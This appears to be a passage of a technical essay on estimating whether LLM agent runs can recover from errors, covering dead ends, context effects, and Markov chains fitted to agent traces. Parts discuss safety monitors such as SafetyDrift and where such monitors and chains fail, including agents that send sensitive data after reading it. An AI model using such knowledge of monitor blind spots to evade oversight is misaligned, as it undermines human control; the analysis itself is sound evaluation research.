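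If an action is any text, installing a program doesn't add an action. The agent could always type the program's name, but it got an error message until the program was installed, so the installation changes what the command does. If the agent instead writes a script that rebuilds the project and runs all the tests, one short command can replace ten longer ones. The agent then has fewer chances to make a mistake, so V^π may rise even if V* was already 1.

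Permissions can change V* itself. Suppose a nightly backup contains the overwritten file, but only administrators can read it. L is then a dead end for an agent that can never get access, but not for one that can ask the user for it. Whether L counts as a dead end therefore depends on whether the model of the environment includes the user and how likely the user is to agree. A list of actions compiled from old runs is also likely to miss scripts and tools that later agents create.

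### Keeping only the frequent actions

One way to make the action set manageable again is to ignore whatever the agent rarely does. *Where to Search* (Song, 2025) represents an agent as a table that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of input and output. In a "crisp" agent every number is 0 or 1, so the table is a graph with an arrow from input to output wherever the number is 1. Distances in this graph work as they do in the backward search for dead ends.

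Song tested this on an agent that searches for a formula to fit a dataset. At each step the agent receives one formula and proposes another. Ten runs produced 34,651 input-output pairs. Song drew an arrow from one formula to another if the first had been an input more than once and the second had followed it in more than a tenth of those cases. The threshold is meant to filter out outputs due to random sampling. The resulting graph had more than 3,300 nodes, and only about 2% of them were part of a loop, so this search rarely returned to a formula it had left.

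The same threshold would remove the dead end from the coding example. The agent goes from R to L with probability 10%, and from W to L with probability 0.8 × 0.125, also 10%. Neither figure is above a tenth, so if the log matches these probabilities, L has no incoming arrows, even though 10.8% of all runs end up there.

A threshold on single arrows can also be wrong in the other direction. A path of ten arrows, each with a probability of 0.11, counts as reachable, although the agent follows it about 3 times in 10 billion. If the agent can write a correct edit in twenty different ways and uses each 5% of the time, all twenty disappear. Inputs that occur only once disappear too, which would leave almost nothing of a log in which every input is a full history. Song's graph avoids this because its nodes are formulas, which recur.

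Song also proposes a graded measure, the coverage index. Let N_n be the number of paths of length n between two nodes, and let p be the smallest number between 0 and 1 at which Σ N_n pⁿ reaches 1. The index is 1 − p. More paths and shorter paths raise the index. If there is only one path, the sum reaches 1 only at p = 1, so the index is 0, the same as when there is no path. The index for reaching Solved would therefore be 0 both from W, where the only path leads through R, and from L, where there is no path. The distances to Solved, 2 from W and infinity from L, do distinguish them.

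### Mapping thoughts to a fixed list

The other approach is to assign every text to one of a short list of actions. Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, do this for agents that diagnose failures in IT systems. Their "digital-twin MDP" is a small model of how the agent reasons. A language model extracts the abstract action from the record of each turn. This action is the system component the agent chose to examine next. In the simplest version, the state gives every component a 2 if the agent currently considers it the primary failure, a 1 if the agent thinks it failed as a consequence, and a 0 if it seems normal.

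From 819 recorded runs with 12,079 turns, the team learned which components are worth examining in each state. They used this to steer agents by suggesting components in the prompt, skipping unpromising ones or changing the order. Diagnoses improved in six test scenarios. The gains were statistically significant for the versions that added component types or used distances in the system's dependency graph, but not for the version that used names alone.

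The mapping discards how the agent examines a component, including the exact command. This may not matter much for diagnosis, but it would matter for repair, where "work on the database" could mean reading a log or deleting a table. The case study covers only diagnosis, so it has no abstract action for overwriting a file and no state corresponding to L.

The state also records the agent's opinion, which may be wrong. "The database is the primary failure" can be the right diagnosis in one incident and the wrong one in another, so a single label can cover both R and W. The list of states is finite but long, since 20 components allow 3^20 combinations, or about 3.5 billion. The version based on names doesn't carry over to a system with different components, which is why the team also tried distances. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they give up generality to make learning from limited data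 feasible. They show that the abstraction helps an agent decide where to look next, but they don't test whether it is lumpable.

### A threshold and a named policy

A threshold on the probability of success makes more sense than one on single actions. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) use such a threshold in *The Invisible Leash?* for models answering questions with checkable answers. They count a question as accessible if the total probability of a correct response exceeds some ε under a stated sampling procedure, including the temperature and any truncation.

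Their results show that what a model "can" solve depends heavily on the threshold. On a set of dice problems, one model solved none on the first attempt, 54% within 2,048 attempts and all of them within 8,192. On a leg-counting task, further training raised the share of questions solved on the first attempt from 4% to 28%. But with 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 40% and the trained one only 30%, so which model can solve more questions depends on the number of attempts allowed. An agent seldom has a thousand attempts mid-run, because each one may change the machine, so the threshold should reflect the number it has.

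A threshold also requires a policy. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies which outputs a user can get from a model by choosing the prompts. Under its basic definition, an output is reachable if some sequence of prompts produces it. The paper estimates which outputs are reachable by drawing prompts from a chosen distribution and disregarding outputs whose probability falls below a threshold. An output that only one unusual prompt can produce may then count as unreachable, but it could count as reachable if the prompts were chosen differently.

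For agent runs, a usable claim would specify the agent's model, sampling setting, tools, permissions, and step budget, and state that this agent reaches the goal from the current state with probability at least ε. In the coding example, W is recoverable for the agent at ε = 0.1 but not at ε = 0.5. To get closer to V*, one can name several policies and take the best. These could be the agent unchanged, the agent instructed to re-read the evidence, and a human engineer with an hour to spare. If only the engineer reaches the threshold, the work can still be saved, but the agent shouldn't continue alone.

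## Does the agent's context change what it can recover from?

A particular agent's context does change what it can recover from. A language model's weights stay fixed during a run, and at each step the model computes the probabilities of its next output from the text in its context. Its policy, π(a | c), is therefore a function of the context c, not of the machine's state. Two runs can both be in W, with identical files and V*(W) = 1, and still have different chances of success because the agent has read different text in each.

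### Two contexts in W

In the coding example, when the agent is in W, it re-reads the evidence 20% of the time. Suppose this figure is an average over two kinds of runs. In four runs out of five, the wrong diagnosis is listed in the agent's notes as established, and in the rest it is listed as doubtful. Once the agent reaches R, it edits carefully 90% of the time in both kinds of runs.

| Context in W | Chance of re-reading | Success probability |
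|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis presented as established | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Diagnosis flagged as doubtful | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |

The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.18, which is the V^π(W) calculated earlier, but each run in W has either a 9% or a 54% chance of success. If new instructions led the agent to flag its doubts in half of all runs, the average would rise to 0.315, even though the agent would behave the same way in each context as before. V^π(W) therefore has no single value, because the chance of success depends on the context as well as on W.

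### The run as a process over pairs

Let e be the state of the environment and c the context. One step of the run then works as follows:

1. The model draws an action a with probability π(a | c).
2. The environment moves to e′ and returns an output o with probability P(e′, o | e, a).
3. The program around the model builds the next context, c′ = U(c, a, o), usually by appending the action and the output.

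The success probability belongs to the pair:

V^π(e, c) = Σ π(a | c) P(e′, o | e, a) V^π(e′, U(c, a, o)),

where the sum runs over all a, e′ and o. The value is 1 if the run has reached the goal and 0 if it has ended without reaching it.

The context c and the environment state e affect each other only through actions and outputs, so the context can describe the environment incorrectly.

### Same environment, different text

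Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this directly. They used a benchmark in which an agent looks up values with tools and enters them into a grid. At 319 moments after an agent had entered a wrong value, they restored the environment, edited only the record of the run, and let another model continue for up to 24 steps. The score is the share of the next few unfinished entries, usually three, that were correct at the end. These are the averages for two models, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5:

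| Record that the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Original record | 50.1% |
| Original plus a note without any information | 50.6% |
| Original plus a true note naming the error and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Record rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The grid contained the same wrong value in all four cases. The true note and the rewritten record both showed the correct value, but results improved with the note and got worse with the rewritten record. If the models simply copied values they could see, the rewritten record should have led to better results than the original.

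Perhaps the models treat the record as a list of what is left to do and skip whatever it marks as done. This can't be the whole explanation, because more of the loss fell on other entries than on the one marked as done. The note and the rewritten record also differ in source as well as truth, since the note came as a user message and the false entry appeared as the agent's own action.

In a second experiment, the team used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code. They stopped the agent just after it had changed a database. Then they varied two things independently: whether the change was really in the database, and whether the message the agent had received reported success or failure. The same two models completed the whole task at these rates:

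| Database | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is present | 48.9% | 38.5% |
| Change is missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |

Within each row the environment is the same, so the gaps of 10 and 17 points come from the context alone. In tasks where the change had added a database row, claude-sonnet-5 also added a duplicate in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. The wording may explain part of this difference, since only the failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed.

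Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the AppWorld experiment with six more models, bringing the total to eight. In seven of the eight, the advantage of a success message depended on whether the change was present in the database, at the 95% confidence level. The exception was gpt-4o-mini, which repeated the request in more than half of its runs regardless of the message and the state of the database.

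### Taking over another agent's run

In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a phone. They found the first recoverable error in each recorded run and restored the phone to its state just after that error. Either the agent that had made the error or a different one then took over.

The context in this design is h = Φ_π(task, observations, responses), where the formatting function Φ_π depends on the agent that takes over. The program rewrites the recorded steps in that agent's format and leaves out any summary that mentions a mistake. The agent therefore reads the steps as its own past actions and has to notice for itself that something is wrong.

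Six agents supplied errors, and each tried to recover from the errors of all six. Qwen3-VL-4B recovered from none of its own errors but from 47% of Gemini Flash 3.0's. GUI-Owl-32B recovered from 10% of its own and 41% of Gemini's. Gemini's errors were the easiest for nearly every agent, including Gemini, which recovered from 53% of them, so these results don't show that agents do better with a history they didn't write. Each history also came with its own phone state, so comparing an agent's own errors with another agent's changes both the history and the phone state.

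Comparing different agents on the same errors is cleaner because it holds the phone state and the recorded steps fixed. The six agents' success rates on Gemini's errors ranged from 41% to 82%, though there were only 17 such cases. The program around the model also matters. In the 80 cases that human experts had checked, Gemini Flash 3.0 recovered 27.5% of the time with a simple prompt and 67.5% of the time inside MobileRun, a framework that makes the model reassess the situation and replan.

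### When errors lead to more errors

An agent's own mistakes stay in its context and can make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calls this self-conditioning. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to words. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, without reasoning first. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each addition separately, so an earlier wrong total didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

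The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became. This was true even of very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gives an extreme example with a small model, Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning. The model had to number the records it processed. About 100 steps into each run, Serval raised the number in the model's last answer by 10. When he checked 16 to 20 steps later, all 20 runs were still counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count preceded every message, all 20 returned to the correct count within two steps, with no change to the model's weights.

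Sinha and colleagues found that the effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before they answer. These models were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Showing ordinary models only the most recent turns also helped, but this works because the task requires only the latest total from earlier turns.

Whether reasoning also protects agents in realistic tasks is less clear. *AndroidFlux* reports success from just before and just after the first error, for 312 cases that a language model had checked:

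| Agent | Resumed before the error | Resumed after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 40.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 58.3% | 61.5% |

Several newer models lose little or nothing, but Qwen3.8-27B loses 9 points with reasoning on. The error changes the phone's state as well as the history, so these gaps don't measure self-conditioning alone. After the error, GPT-5.6 Terra did better with reasoning than without it (43% against 32%), but Qwen3-VL-32B did worse (21% against 34%). Lim and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps here only if the model learned it while training on screen-based tasks.

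A failed history does not always do harm. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, inserted steps from earlier runs into the histories of research agents. In routine tasks such as predicting material properties, steps from failed runs made little difference, while one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve results. In harder tasks, such as working out a molecule's structure from measurements, only a nearly complete successful run helped.

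### What changes within a single run

The coding example assumed that the agent re-reads the evidence with the same probability every time it is in W. In a real run, the step budget shrinks, the program may summarize old messages, and the agent may write notes to itself. Each of these can change the chance of success even if the files stay the same.

With n steps left, the value becomes V_n(e, c), an average of the values V_(n−1) one step later. If the program also displays the number of remaining steps, the budget becomes part of the context and so affects the choice of action too. Pakhomov and colleagues found that the budget also affects comparisons between contexts. In the grid task, agents with the rewritten record used all 24 steps in 80% of runs, compared with 60% for agents with the true note, so some of the measured loss may come from running out of steps.

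Summarization replaces a long context with a short one between two steps. The environment and the weights stay the same, but the policy can change abruptly. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model behaves better on a short context than on a long one, and proposes summarizing before the model's reasoning gets worse. But a summary can omit information the agent needs.

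*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by giving models different records of the same unfinished work. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 44.7% of 739 tasks when it received only the latest messages, in 52.1% with a structured summary of the same length, and in 57.9% with the full history. The other five models also did best with the full history.

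Sometimes, however, an agent does better with a summary than with the full history. In *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang et al., 2026), one model took over a series of related tasks from another and tended to copy habits from the history, such as the level of detail in search queries. When Qwen3.5-27B took over from the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it completed 29.9% of the remaining tasks with a summary and 23.7% with the full history. In the opposite direction, the smaller model completed only 14.7% with a summary and 28.6% with the full history. A summary can therefore raise or lower V^π, depending on whether the habits it removes were good and how much useful information it also removes.

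When an agent starts keeping notes, its earlier failures can become a poor guide to its later attempts. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) used 800 simulated household tasks that each model had failed three times without notes. Once the agents could keep notes on their failures, they solved some of these tasks. The three failures were evidence only about the agent with an empty memory.

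### Restoring the world but keeping the lesson

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, use this difference deliberately. In their method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, the policy depends on the goal g, the history h and a separate memory M. A reviewing model checks the run from time to time, and if it judges that the agent is on the wrong track, the system goes back from step t to an earlier step r:

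(s_t, h_t, M) → (s_r, h_r, M⁺).

The environment s and the history h return to their earlier versions, but the memory keeps what the agent has learned. M⁺ contains the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and an analysis of the latest failure. It leaves out claims about the current situation, such as which objects the agent is carrying, because going back may have made them false. Without this rule, the agent could end up in the worst case in the AppWorld table, where the record shows a success that isn't present in the environment.

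The team tested the parts separately on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, with DeepSeek-V3 as the model. The plain agent succeeded in 67.9% of tasks. Going back without keeping a lesson gave 69.4%, keeping a lesson without going back gave 70.5%, and doing both gave 76.8%. But with Qwen3.8-27B on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, the method reached 50.7%, while Reflexion, a method based on written lessons, reached 52.6%. Yu and colleagues blame this partly on the 24-step limit, which left little time for a second attempt.

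After such a rollback, the environment is back in an earlier state, but the pair of state and context is new because the context has changed. Suppose the coding agent keeps patching in W, fails, and returns to W with a note that the diagnosis was probably wrong. Its chance of success is then closer to 0.54 than to 0.09. Counting a success on this second attempt as evidence about the first would make the original situation look much easier to recover from than it was.

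### Adding the context to the state

The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes agents on long tasks as non-Markovian because their decisions depend on history. The usual reply is that the chosen state was too small. If the state includes the context, the stored memory and the remaining budget along with the environment, the next state depends only on the current one and the action. Self-conditioning fits this model too, because earlier errors affect the agent only through text that it can still read. The reply holds only if the weights, the sampling settings and the surrounding program stay fixed, and companies sometimes update the models they host.

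The reply is correct but hard to use, because contexts, like full histories, almost never repeat. Summaries could in principle merge different histories into one context, but a model rarely writes the same summary twice. The values also don't carry over between agents, because each agent formats even the same recorded steps as different text. These problems mainly affect V^π, since V* depends on the context only when the context holds information found nowhere else.

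A simpler option is to keep only a label for the context. In W, the labels "established" and "doubtful" are enough, because the example assumes that nothing else in the context matters. For real agents, someone has to find out which differences matter, and in the AppWorld results the effect of the context depended on the environment. A success message raised the success rate when the change was present and lowered it when the change was missing, so a model of those runs needs a separate value for each of the four combinations of message and change. It also needs separate values for each agent, since the message made much less difference to gpt-4o-mini than to most of the other models.

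## Can a finite Markov chain be learned from recorded runs?

A program can fit a finite Markov chain to almost any set of recorded runs, but the chain can miss the agent's dead ends even when it matches the overall success rate exactly. An agent's full situation almost never repeats, so the usual approach is to give each recorded step one of a few labels, treat the labels as states, and count how often one label follows another. The result is an absorbing Markov chain, which moves between unfinished states until it reaches success or failure and then stays there.

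### From recorded steps to a chain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a complete pipeline of this kind, called TraceToChain. It works as follows:

1. Describe each step by a list of numbers. Simple rules can supply them from the type of tool, the error code and whether the step is a retry. Alternatively, a text encoder can convert the agent's written reasoning into numbers.
2. Group similar steps into m clusters. The pipeline starts with every step in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. It tries several values of m and keeps the one with the best-separated clusters. Each cluster becomes a state, such as "plan", "tool call" or "retry".
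3. Count the transitions. Let c_ij be the number of times state j directly follows state i, and c_i the total number of recorded moves out of i, including those that ended a run.
4. Turn the counts into probabilities with Laplace smoothing, which adds a constant α to every count: Q_ij = (c_ij + α) / (c_i + α(m + 2)). The 2 stands for success and failure, whose probabilities get the same treatment. The pipeline uses α = 1.

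The matrix Q now holds the transitions between unfinished states. Let g_j be the estimated probability that a run in state j succeeds on its next step. The chance of eventual success follows from the matrix

N = (I − Q)⁻¹ = I + Q + Q² + …,

where I is the identity matrix. The entry N_ij is the expected number of visits to state j in a run that starts in i, and the chance of success from i is the sum of N_ij g_j over all j.

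In the coding example with exact probabilities, a run from Start visits R 0.68 times on average, W 0.4 times and L 0.108 times. Only R leads directly to Solved, with probability 0.9, so the chance of success is 0.68 × 0.9 = 0.612, as before. Stopping the series early gives the chance of success within a step limit, which is 0.54 for two steps and 0.612 for three.

### Testing whether the labels are good enough

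The formula relies on the assumption that the next label depends only on the current one, so TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two tests.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the distribution of step counts in successful runs with the distribution the chain predicts for them. It rejects the chain if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is too big to attribute to chance.

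The other test uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to compare the chain with a second-order model, in which the next label depends on the last two labels. The second-order model always fits the data at least as well, but it has more parameters, so the criterion penalizes it for them:

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁).

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of the data under each model and k is the number of free parameters. The pipeline keeps the first-order chain if ΔAIC is positive.

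The timing test isn't enough to show that a first-order chain fits the runs. In an experiment with 15 sets of artificial runs generated from a process with second-order memory, the timing test rejected the first-order chain for none of the sets, while AIC rejected it for all of them. Memory can change where a run goes next while barely affecting how long successes take. The timing test also leaves out failed runs, which are the ones that pass through dead ends.

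The main validation used artificial runs too. For each of seven types of agent, the researchers generated 400 runs from a known Markov chain and added noise to the features. They fitted a chain to half of the runs and predicted the other half. For every step limit up to 50, the predicted success rate was within 5.3 percentage points of the actual one. The pipeline can therefore recover a Markov chain from runs generated by one, but this doesn't establish whether real agent runs behave like a Markov chain. The paper leaves raw runs from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, to future work.

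In real runs, the next state depends on earlier states as well as the current one. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) fitted a chain to 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet on simulated office and computer administration tasks. Its labels are five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", based on the data the agent has read, the tools it has used and whether its actions can be undone. The current level alone predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding the one before that raised it to 83.6%. A statistical test clearly rejected the first-order assumption.

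Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the first-order chain anyway, because a second-order version of their violation alarm had the same detection and false alarm rates. This is a good reason if the chain only has to trigger an alarm at a threshold, but a weaker one if we want to estimate the probability of recovery from each state.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, found a similar pattern in runs of the coding agent SWE-agent. Knowing the agent's last activity left 1.06 bits of uncertainty about its next one, knowing the last two left 0.80, and adding a third made almost no difference. For the web-browsing dataset Mind2Web, their estimate rose from 0.74 to 0.79 bits when they added the second activity. True uncertainty can't increase with more information, so there was probably too little data for the comparison.

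*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) tests for memory in two other ways. It checks whether the observed two-step transition probabilities match the square of the one-step matrix, as they must in a first-order chain, and it compares first- and second-order models using a different penalty for extra parameters. The first-order model scored better in most runs of reasoning models. But the sequences in that paper describe phases of a model's reasoning, whereas an agent also works on a machine, where damage can persist without showing up in later labels.

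### Smoothing removes dead ends

Suppose TraceToChain finds six clusters and one of them is a trap. All 40 logged moves from this state lead back to it. This can easily happen because the pipeline records no ending for a run that somebody cut off.

With α = 1, the state's self-loop gets probability 41/48, and the other five clusters, success and failure get 1/48 each. When the chain eventually leaves the state, all seven exits are equally likely. The chance of success from this state is therefore at least 1/7, about 14%, before counting paths through the other clusters. No recorded run left the state, so this chance comes entirely from the smoothing.

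More data of the same kind doesn't lower the estimate. With 4,000 recorded self-loops, the chain takes much longer to leave the state, but one in seven exits still leads directly to success. A step limit makes the estimate more sensible. Within 20 steps, the direct exit gives a success probability of 13.7% with 40 recorded self-loops and 0.5% with 4,000.

Recorded failures help too. In 1,000 runs of the coding example, about 108 would enter L, and all of them would fail. A smoothed chain would then give L a success probability of about 2%, which is close enough to zero for many purposes. But the backward search for dead ends will never find L, because the chain contains a direct transition from L to Solved. Smoothing this way gives every unfinished state such a transition, so the search will find no dead ends whatever the data.

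The pipeline's uncertainty intervals don't reveal the problem either, because they are computed on the assumption that every transition has a positive probability. For the state with 40 self-loops, the 95% interval for success on the next step runs from 0.05% to 7.5%, which excludes zero even though no success has been observed there. This property is useful in other applications. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017) uses Laplace smoothing to get a chain that can move from any state to any other, but a model of dead ends must not allow this.

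### Sparse data create false ones

TraceToChain smooths its counts because a transition can be possible even if it is missing from the log. Without smoothing, the chain gives every missing transition zero probability. If only five recorded runs pass through W, there is a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance that none of them re-reads the evidence. The unsmoothed chain then shows no way to recover from W, although this agent recovers 18% of the time and a better policy always does.

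Cho and colleagues calculate that 693 runs are enough to see all 51 transitions in their model of SWE-agent with 95% probability, provided that each occurs in at least 1% of runs. Rarer transitions can still be missing. Their method then deletes any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state. This removes oddities, but it can also remove the only recorded recovery from a state, and with it the proof that the state isn't a dead end.

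Their data also contain states that look like dead ends but probably aren't. In the SWE-agent runs, 16 of 25 states appeared only in failed runs. These states corresponded to rare variants of tool output, and an unusual word in the output seems unlikely to make a bug impossible to fix. About 84% of all runs failed, so a harmless state that only five runs visit has a 43% chance of appearing only in failed ones.

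Distinguishing a real trap from a state the agent rarely leaves requires an assumption from outside the data. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm that detects when a run has probably entered a set of states it will never leave. The algorithm requires only one fact about the chain, its smallest transition probability. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) uses the same kind of assumption, a lower bound on that probability, and describes it as realistic in many applications.

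The conclusion depends heavily on the lower bound assumed for the probability of each possible exit. If the bound is 0.1, a state that isn't a trap would produce 40 self-loops in a row at most 1.5% of the time. If it is 0.01, that could happen up to 67% of the time, so the 40 self-loops are hardly evidence of a trap. Sampling without truncation can produce any text, so language-model agents have no natural bound and someone has to choose one.

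Knowledge of the system can also show which transitions have zero probability. Dhodapkar and Pishori define data exposure as the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, so it can never fall. A modeler can therefore set the probability of any transition to a lower exposure level to zero without estimating it from recorded runs.

### A merged state can fit the total exactly

Clustering can hide a dead end even with unlimited data and no smoothing. In both R and L, the agent edits files and runs tests, so a method that clusters by tool type and error code has little basis for separating them and may merge them into one state, M.

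In 1,000 runs, the log would contain 788 moves starting from M on average. Of these, 612 lead to Solved, 108 to Failed, and 68 are moves from R to L, which now look like self-loops. The chance of success from M is therefore 612 / (788 − 68) = 0.85. From W, 30% of moves lead to M and the rest fail, so the value of W is 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255.

| State | True success probability | In the chain with R and L merged |
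|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| W | 0.18 | 0.255 |
| L | 0 | 0.85 |

The dead end has disappeared, and the value of W is also wrong, even though W wasn't merged. The success rate for whole runs is still exactly right.

It was also right when we merged R and W earlier, and this is no coincidence. Let n_z be the average number of visits to label z per run. Each visit either begins a run or follows a visit to some label y, so

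n_z = s_z + Σ n_y Q_yz,

where s_z is the share of runs that begin in z. The expected visits in the fitted chain satisfy the same equations, which have only one solution. The chain therefore has the same average visits as the log, and the same success rate. This works for any labels, even random ones, as long as the runs are complete and the counts unsmoothed. A chain that reproduces an agent's success rate on the data it came from has passed no test at all.

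The tests of fit do better here. A run that enters M from Start is always in R and has a 90% chance of solving the task on its next step, while a run that enters M from M is always in L and has no chance of doing so. With 1,000 runs, AIC would easily detect this difference. The timing test would also reject the merged chain, because 88% of real successes take two steps and the chain predicts 76%. With 100 runs, the timing test would need a gap of about 17 points to reject the chain, and this gap is 12. The two-step comparison also shows the error, since the merged chain predicts that 84% of runs in M succeed within two steps, but only 78% do.

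But all these tests can detect the damage only if it changes the labels. If the agent overwrote the file ten steps ago and has edited and tested normally since, its last two labels are the same as in an undamaged run, so a second-order model cannot distinguish the two runs.

Pooling runs from different tasks causes similar errors. When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all their runs, an agent at the "mild" risk level had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at the "critical" level. Mild states came disproportionately from research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while critical states came from all kinds of tasks. Within each type of task, higher levels carried more risk.

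*Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests a check for hidden differences of this kind. If an agent solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, its average success rate is 60%. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, two attempts at the same task would both succeed 36% of the time, but here they both succeed 45% of the time. A gap like this is a sign that a single chain is averaging over cases that differ.

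The choice of final states also affects what a chain predicts. In the *SafetyDrift* chain, every state eventually leads to a violation with probability 1, even though only 2 of 67 debugging runs and 4 of 90 administration runs contained one. Dhodapkar and Pishori say this happens because risk can only accumulate. But the chain also has no final state for a task that ended safely, so a harmless run continues in the model until it commits a violation. They note that real agents stop when they finish, and instead use the risk of a violation within a fixed number of steps.

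### Finer states have less data behind them

Recording more in each state helps avoid bad mergers, but it leaves fewer steps to estimate each transition. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, measured this on a multinational company's purchasing log, with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. The log records the work of employees and ordinary software, not language-model agents. Pal and Bhattacharya call the share of steps that fall into rarely seen state-action pairs the state-action blind mass.

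| What the state records | States | State-action pairs | Steps in pairs seen fewer than 200 times | Steps in pairs seen fewer than 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current activity | 42 | 498 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Also item type and an invoice-checking rule | 190 | 1,217 | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Also order value and whether a person or a program acted | 668 | 3,262 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

At a fixed threshold, the finest states have four to six times as much blind mass as the coarsest. The blind masses of 1.65% and 12.53% in the paper's abstract both belong to the 668-state model, at thresholds of 50 and 1,000 observations respectively. The abstract mentions them together with the growth from 42 to 668 states, so the rise can look like an effect of adding states.

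Counting only states makes the data seem more complete than they are. In the finest model, 4.6% of steps come from states seen fewer than 1,000 times, but 12.5% come from state-action pairs seen that rarely. The pairs matter more for recoverability because the action that leads out of a bad state may be one that people rarely take there.

Agent logs are usually far smaller. The *SafetyDrift* runs contain 2,947 steps, less than one for each of the 3,262 pairs in the purchasing model. A description of an agent's situation would also need more than five fields. Pal and Bhattacharya expect that adding memory, retrieved documents or conversation history would usually worsen the shortage of data. Irrelevant details would also spread the data across more states without making those states any better.

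### Predicting failure with few states

Cho and colleagues go to the other extreme and use the agent's last activity as its state. Their method arranges all recorded runs in a tree, where runs share a branch until their activities differ. It then merges all points that come immediately after the same activity, such as a search. The result is a finite-state machine with one state per activity plus a starting state. For twelve public datasets, including coding, web browsing and customer service, these machines have 7 to 43 states.

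A machine this small can predict failure fairly well. The researchers scored its predictions by the probability that a random failed run receives a higher risk estimate than a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. On runs outside the training data, the scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 across nine datasets, and the score for SWE-agent was 0.80.

Most of this information comes from how often a run visits each state, how long its messages are there, how many errors occur, and how surprising its transitions are, rather than from the graph of states and transitions. Whether the machine can follow a run from beginning to end predicts almost nothing, with a score of about 0.5. In the customer service datasets, machines built only from successful runs had the same structure as those built only from failed runs. In SWE-agent runs, frequent errors while editing are a sign of trouble, but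 "editing" remains a single state that covers both R and L.

Cho and colleagues also tried a method closer to a reachability calculation, based on the monitoring system ProbGuard. They estimated the chance that a run would soon reach an activity typical of failed runs. This method scored an average of 0.64 on five datasets, compared with 0.82 for their own features, even though they chose the best of 20 settings for each dataset. ProbGuard normally relies on handwritten conditions, which these datasets lack, so the result is better evidence about activity labels than about ProbGuard. When the state is only the last activity, where a run can go next predicts poorly how it will end.

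A high score also doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. Cho and colleagues tested a simple monitor that flags SWE-agent runs after about a third of their steps. Of the runs it flagged, 86% failed, but so did 84% of all runs. Even if we could predict failure perfectly, we couldn't conclude that a run was unrecoverable, because most runs that reach W fail even though W is recoverable.

### A chain has no choices

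All these chains describe the agent that produced the recorded runs. The agent's choices are part of the transition probabilities, so the formula with N estimates V^π, and V* doesn't appear in the model. A dead end in such a chain is a state from which this agent never reached the goal in the recorded runs.

Dhodapkar and Pishori define a "point of no return" as a state from which the chance of a violation within five steps exceeds 85%. In research and communication tasks, the "elevated" risk level qualifies because the chance from there is 96.9%. But an agent at that level can still remove the customer data before it sends the email, or not send it at all. The chain shows only that this agent almost never does either. The 96.9% may also be an overestimate, because the labels record that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, not whether the email contained any.

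One can edit a chain by hand to estimate what a different agent would achieve. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes this for local changes such as a new fallback tool. In the coding example, the chain with R and L merged matched the original agent perfectly. If W always led to R, however, that chain would predict a success rate of 0.85, while the true rate would be 0.9. Either change requires knowing where the new action leads, because the log doesn't contain the results of actions the agent never took.

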